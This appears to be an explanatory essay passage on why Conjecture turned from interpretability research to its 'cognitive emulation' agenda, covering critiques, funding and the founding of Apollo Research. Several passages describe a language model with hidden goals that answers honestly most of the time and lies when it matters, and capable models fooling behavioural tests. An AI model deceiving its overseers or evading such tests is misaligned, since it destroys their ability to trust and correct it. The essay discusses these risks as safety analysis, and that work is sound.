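In its retrospective, Conjecture admitted that its research had not resolved inner alignment or the related problem of choosing the right goal to train for. CoEm would not resolve inner alignment either, but it would give unwanted goals fewer chances to form and fewer ways to affect the world.

Someone could rebuild the maze robot on this principle:

1. A neural network turns the camera's pictures into a map that marks the walls and exits.
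2. Ordinary code finds the shortest route to an exit on the map.
3. Ordinary code turns the wheels to follow the route.

In a single network trained from camera to wheels, a preference for green lamps could affect every turn. In the rebuilt robot, the network doesn't set the robot's route. If every exit in its training pictures had a lamp over it, it might still learn to mark lamps as exits, but the mistake would appear on the map, where anyone could compare it with the maze. If nobody checked, the robot would still drive to the lamp. Dividing up the job makes a wrong lesson easier to notice and limits the harm it can do, but doesn't make the network less likely to learn it.

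One can put a rough number on how much influence a component has left. A choice among *n* options carries at most

log₂ *n* bits

of information, so an answer of yes or no carries at most one. If a language model answers one such question about each of 10,000 invoices, it contributes no more than 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters of plain text. If it wrote the whole invoicing program, 1,000 lines of 40 characters would come to 320,000 bits, and the program could do anything the computer allowed. But bits don't measure harm, since a single wrong "yes" could approve a fatal dose of a drug. Builders would have to limit which questions a network may answer as well as how much it may say.

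The problem is harder when the component is a large language model. GPT-4 acquired any goals it has during training, before anyone put it in a CoEm, and asking it only about invoices doesn't remove them. It could answer 9,999 questions honestly and lie about the one that mattered, and every answer in the log would look plausible. CoEm has no way to detect such a goal. It relies on the model having too little information to recognise a chance to act on the goal and too little power to use that chance. A small model trained for one purpose would be safer in this respect, because it would know less about the world outside its task.

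Builders need to know what a component could do before they can decide how small it has to be, and this is one of the questions interpretability was meant to answer. A reader of the proposal guessed that CoEm would therefore involve a lot of mechanistic interpretability, with researchers explaining the parts of language models until less and less Magic remained. He liked the idea but doubted how far it could get, because the one such result he had studied closely gave a clear match only for a single-layer network doing linear regression. Another reader objected that having several parts doesn't make a system interpretable or easy to correct, and that builders would have to show that their particular design has these properties. Both comments suggest that CoEm reduces the need for interpretability but doesn't eliminate it.

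### Why a company might change its plan

Leahy told Greenberg that Conjecture was "a mission-driven, not a thesis-driven organization". It wanted humanity to get through the arrival of AGI in good shape and did not much mind how, within legal and moral limits. Such a company will choose whatever it expects to help most, so its choice is weaker evidence of what it thinks is possible.

Let *T* be the number of years until researchers understand networks well enough to trust them, and *A* the number of years until AGI. The chance that understanding comes in time is

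P(*T* < *A*)

Someone who thinks trained networks will never make sense would put the chance of interpretability succeeding before AGI at zero. Someone who is certain that researchers will succeed in exactly ten years, but thinks there is a 95% chance of AGI before then, would put it at 5%. Both might abandon interpretability for a plan with a 10% chance, even though they disagree about whether anyone can understand a network.

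The best plan for a new team also depends on how many people are already working on each one. Suppose interpretability has a 20% chance of success, and one more team would raise it to 20.5%. Another plan has only a 2% chance, but nobody else will try it. The team would add half a percentage point by joining the interpretability researchers and two points by pursuing the other plan, so it should choose the other plan despite its lower chance of success. One sceptical reader of the proposal reasoned this way. He thought trying to understand or control Magic was somewhat more promising than CoEm, but so many people were doing it that perhaps somebody should try something else.

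Another reader drew the opposite conclusion and greatly lowered his expectations of the company. He said a small organisation helps most by making things others can add to their own systems, as Conjecture had done with its interpretability research and simulator theory. He thought CoEm would have almost no effect unless it was extraordinarily successful.

A shortage of time alone can't explain why Conjecture chose CoEm, because Conjecture expected it to be a slow route to AGI. If there was too little time to understand existing networks, there might also be too little to build a replacement. A third reader, who expected dangerous AI within about five years, estimated that a project like this would take 10 to 15 years. He seems to have pictured something closer to a model of the brain than Conjecture intended, but his worry applies to any slow alternative. Conjecture must have expected CoEm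 to become useful sooner than interpretability, expected someone to delay dangerous AI, or had other reasons.

### Disappointing results

Conjecture was unhappy with its results before it changed direction, as we would expect if it changed because its research had gone badly. In the retrospective, it said it was looking for results of the "woah, that really works" kind and had none. Nothing from the following three months clearly met that standard. But disappointment should also have led Conjecture to drop its least successful research first, and its interpretability results were still improving early in 2023.

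Outsiders disagreed about how weak the research was. In June 2023 two people published *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* under the name Omega. They described themselves as a technical AI safety researcher with more than four years' experience and a non-technical member of the effective altruism community, a movement that funds a good deal of AI safety research. They withheld their names because they thought giving them would be professionally unwise.

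Omega judged most of Conjecture's public research to be low quality. It said that all of it together would not meet the standard for an academic workshop paper, which is lower than that for a main conference. In its view, Conjecture published isolated observations without building on them or testing them properly elsewhere, and didn't make clear how confident it was in each hypothesis. Omega thought CoEm was extremely ambitious, would need huge amounts of effort and talent, and couldn't be judged without more detail. If the details were too dangerous to publish, it suggested that Conjecture show them to a few trusted researchers.

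Conjecture's leaders called the critique "a hit piece, whether intentional or not" and declined to answer it point by point. They said it criticised outdated strategies, ignored the current one, and drew mostly on private discussions from August 2022. Omega denied relying mostly on private discussions, saying that over 90% of the critique came from public information and its authors' own views. Omega also said it had not discussed the current strategy in depth because Conjecture had published so little about it. The two sides disagreed less about the research itself. Conjecture agreed that its output had been weak and pointed out that it had already said so publicly.

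Marius Hobbhahn defended some of the research in a comment. He said Conjecture had reacted sensibly to its slow start by trying a new idea about every two weeks and writing up preliminary results, which it had never meant as conference papers. He argued that an organisation looking for rare big successes will have little to show until it finds one, so people should judge its methods as well as its output. He also knew independent researchers who had changed direction because of the work on SVD and sparse autoencoders. Omega asked in reply how anyone could judge an organisation except by its output, and thought $10 million and a team of twenty were a lot to devote to speculation.

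Although Hobbhahn supported Conjecture, he found its output unimpressive so far and did not think CoEm was the most effective thing it could do. He said he had no stake in defending the company, but he had just founded a research organisation with several of its former researchers and was partly defending his colleagues' work. Another commenter, JWS, thought Omega had offered little more than its own opinion as evidence for its verdict on the research.

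Conjecture's early results were weak by its own standard, but they were a poor reason to conclude that the research had reached a dead end, and later events favour Hobbhahn on this point. Omega examined three publications that Conjecture's leaders had been excited about in the third quarter of 2022: the essay on simulators, the polytope paper and the infohazard policy. Omega mentioned sparse autoencoders only in passing, yet within about two years they were among the most popular tools in interpretability.

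### Shortage of money

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its charitable arm, the Future Fund, had been one of the largest new sources of money for AI safety. Twelve days later, Conjecture wrote in its retrospective that funding for alignment was heavily constrained "even before factoring in recent events", which almost certainly meant FTX.

Conjecture said it was concentrating on a single agenda because its funding was limited, though it still believed that a wider range of bets would give the field its best chance. The agenda it chose that November included mechanistic interpretability, so a shortage of money explains why the company narrowed its research, but not why it chose CoEm three months later.

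According to Omega, Conjecture had also tried to raise investment from people sympathetic to effective altruism so that it could become an alignment research organisation, but the round largely failed and the company turned to venture capital. Conjecture didn't address this in its reply, but said it had discussed its plans in August 2022 with the Future Fund's team and about 15 people who helped distribute the fund's money. In the retrospective, it regretted spending so much of its senior staff's time on the usual alignment funders, and wished it had built products and approached venture capitalists sooner.

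Investors had backed Conjecture from the start, so its turn to venture capital was a matter of degree. Omega put the total at roughly $10 million in 2022 and named investors including the founders of the payments company Stripe and FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried. Omega thought many of them had little interest in alignment and that Conjecture would therefore come under pressure to make a profit. Hobbhahn, who had asked current and former staff, believed the investors knew that Conjecture's purpose was to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

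Commercial pressure explains Tactics, the platform Conjecture was offering in 2024, better than it explains the original decision to pursue cognitive emulation. Pressure from investors should have favored something Conjecture could sell quickly. The February 2023 proposal would have been a strange pitch to them, because it offered a slower route to AGI and kept most of the method secret. Conjecture did set up a separate product arm, Lemma Labs, in 2022, and by mid-2023 Omega estimated that a third of the staff worked on products. But Conjecture had designed the product arm to leave its research agenda alone, and the first notable product, Verbalize, turned speech into text, which didn't require a cognitive emulation.

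Money for interpretability didn't disappear either. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023) records a grant of $1,535,480 that June to Hobbhahn's new organisation, with interpretability named as one of its focuses. Apollo had put its first-year funding gap at $1.4 million, which the grant would have covered. This was enough to start a team of eight, though perhaps not to support Conjecture's 22 or more employees. Venture capitalists later paid for interpretability too. Goodfire's *Announcing our 50m Series A* reports a $50 million investment in the interpretability company in 2025. AI was a much bigger business by then, so this doesn't show that Conjecture could have raised money for interpretability two years earlier.

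### Secrecy and regulation

Conjecture probably didn't stop its interpretability research out of fear of helping others build more capable AI. That fear would have been a reason to publish less, but in the retrospective Conjecture promised to publish faster, including work that was imperfect or "sometimes even stupid", except where its infohazard policy forbade this. The report on sparse autoencoders came out the following month. Under the same policy, Conjecture could also have continued the research privately.

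Fear of publishing explains much better why people know so little about CoEm, since Leahy expected a CoEm system to be deadly if its design leaked. But that fear is a reason to keep a chosen method secret, and it applies to CoEm at least as strongly as to interpretability.

New confidence in regulation could have influenced the choice, because a slow and costly design makes more sense if governments hold everyone else back. The retrospective contains an early sign of this confidence. Conjecture had begun by doubting that coordination was possible, but its opinion had "shifted a lot since March". The evidence it gave was all about AI researchers and did not mention governments. Other alignment labs had been keener to cooperate than Conjecture expected, and many machine-learning experts had never heard a strong technical argument for taking alignment seriously.

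By June 2023 Leahy was spending a lot of his time with policymakers, journalists and the public, and he told Greenberg that slowing AI down was attractive and important. The proposal, published four months earlier, contained no plan for a slowdown, which frustrated the reader who expected dangerous AI within five years. Conjecture may have had such a plan and kept it private, but the public record suggests that hope of regulation did more to keep the company committed to CoEm than to make it adopt CoEm in the first place.

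Leahy's dating also counts against some of these explanations. He recalled that the first ideas for CoEm took shape in late summer 2022, before FTX collapsed and before ChatGPT, released on 30 November, made politicians pay attention to AI. Conjecture could already have been disappointed with its research or having trouble raising money. But Leahy was writing about 18 months afterwards, and people can have an idea long before they stake a company on it. Most likely, unimpressive results and a belief that time was short made Conjecture look for an alternative, and a lack of money forced it to choose one. The company could have done this without believing that neural networks would stay opaque forever.

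### The researchers who left

Omega reported that many of Conjecture's interpretability researchers left after the change. The two Conjecture researchers who wrote "Simulators" had already left in late 2022. The timing suggests that the new agenda was a reason for the later departures, but the researchers have not publicly confirmed this. Omega expected Conjecture to want more major changes of direction in the next few years, and warned that its rapid growth would make them harder.

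On 30 May 2023 Hobbhahn announced Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deception. Its starting team included Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who had written Conjecture's report on sparse autoencoders. Millidge soon left on good terms for another job. Sharkey and Braun had seen the same results as Conjecture's leaders and knew the weaknesses of those results well, but they continued working on interpretability.

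Apollo agreed with Conjecture that interpretability was not yet ready for effective use on the most advanced models. It also expected sufficiently capable models to fool every behavioural test, so an auditor would have to look inside them. Apollo was most concerned about a model that appears to share its makers' goals but secretly has others, which is the most dangerous failure of inner alignment. Apollo wanted to detect such hidden goals, while CoEm was meant to leave them little room and little power.

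Apollo acted on the same doubts without abandoning interpretability research. One group would design behavioural tests for immediate use, while the other tried to improve interpretability, partly by continuing an existing approach to superposition. Apollo planned to expand its experiments quickly and drop any method that failed. It also promised that if its best tools proved inadequate for auditing dangerous models, it would say so publicly and argue against building or deploying those models.

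The two organisations also disagreed about the side effects of interpretability research. Leahy told his MIT audience in March that interpretability would probably do more harm than good by default. Two months later Apollo called current interpretability research "strongly net positive for safety in expectation", while accepting that good results might eventually make AI more capable. They judged the same risk differently, and neither had measured it.

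While at Apollo, Sharkey turned from splitting up a network's activity to splitting up its weights, and he has continued this work at Goodfire. The Cognitive Revolution's *Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms* presents this as a response to the limitations of sparse autoencoders. In outline, the method writes the weights *W* as a sum of simpler pieces:

*W* = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ

For any one input, most of the pieces should be unnecessary. A second network predicts which ones matter, and during training the others are randomly weakened to check that the output stays the same. For the maze robot, the ideal result would be a piece that steers it towards green lamps. A sparse autoencoder could show only that the network represents green lamps.

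Goodfire published *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* in May 2026, but Sharkey is still cautious more than three years after leaving Conjecture. According to *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*, the MATS page for people who want to train in alignment research under them, the two are not yet confident that they have the right "type of description" for what a network computes. This is consistent with Leahy's view that understanding would come slowly, and with Sharkey's view that it is worth pursuing.

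Sharkey's research may also lead back towards Conjecture's aim. An earlier page for his trainees mentions that splitting up weights suggests ways to build networks that are interpretable by design. Training would still determine how such a network did its job, whereas Conjecture wanted people to choose the steps. But in both cases, engineers would no longer accept whatever training produces and then try to explain it.
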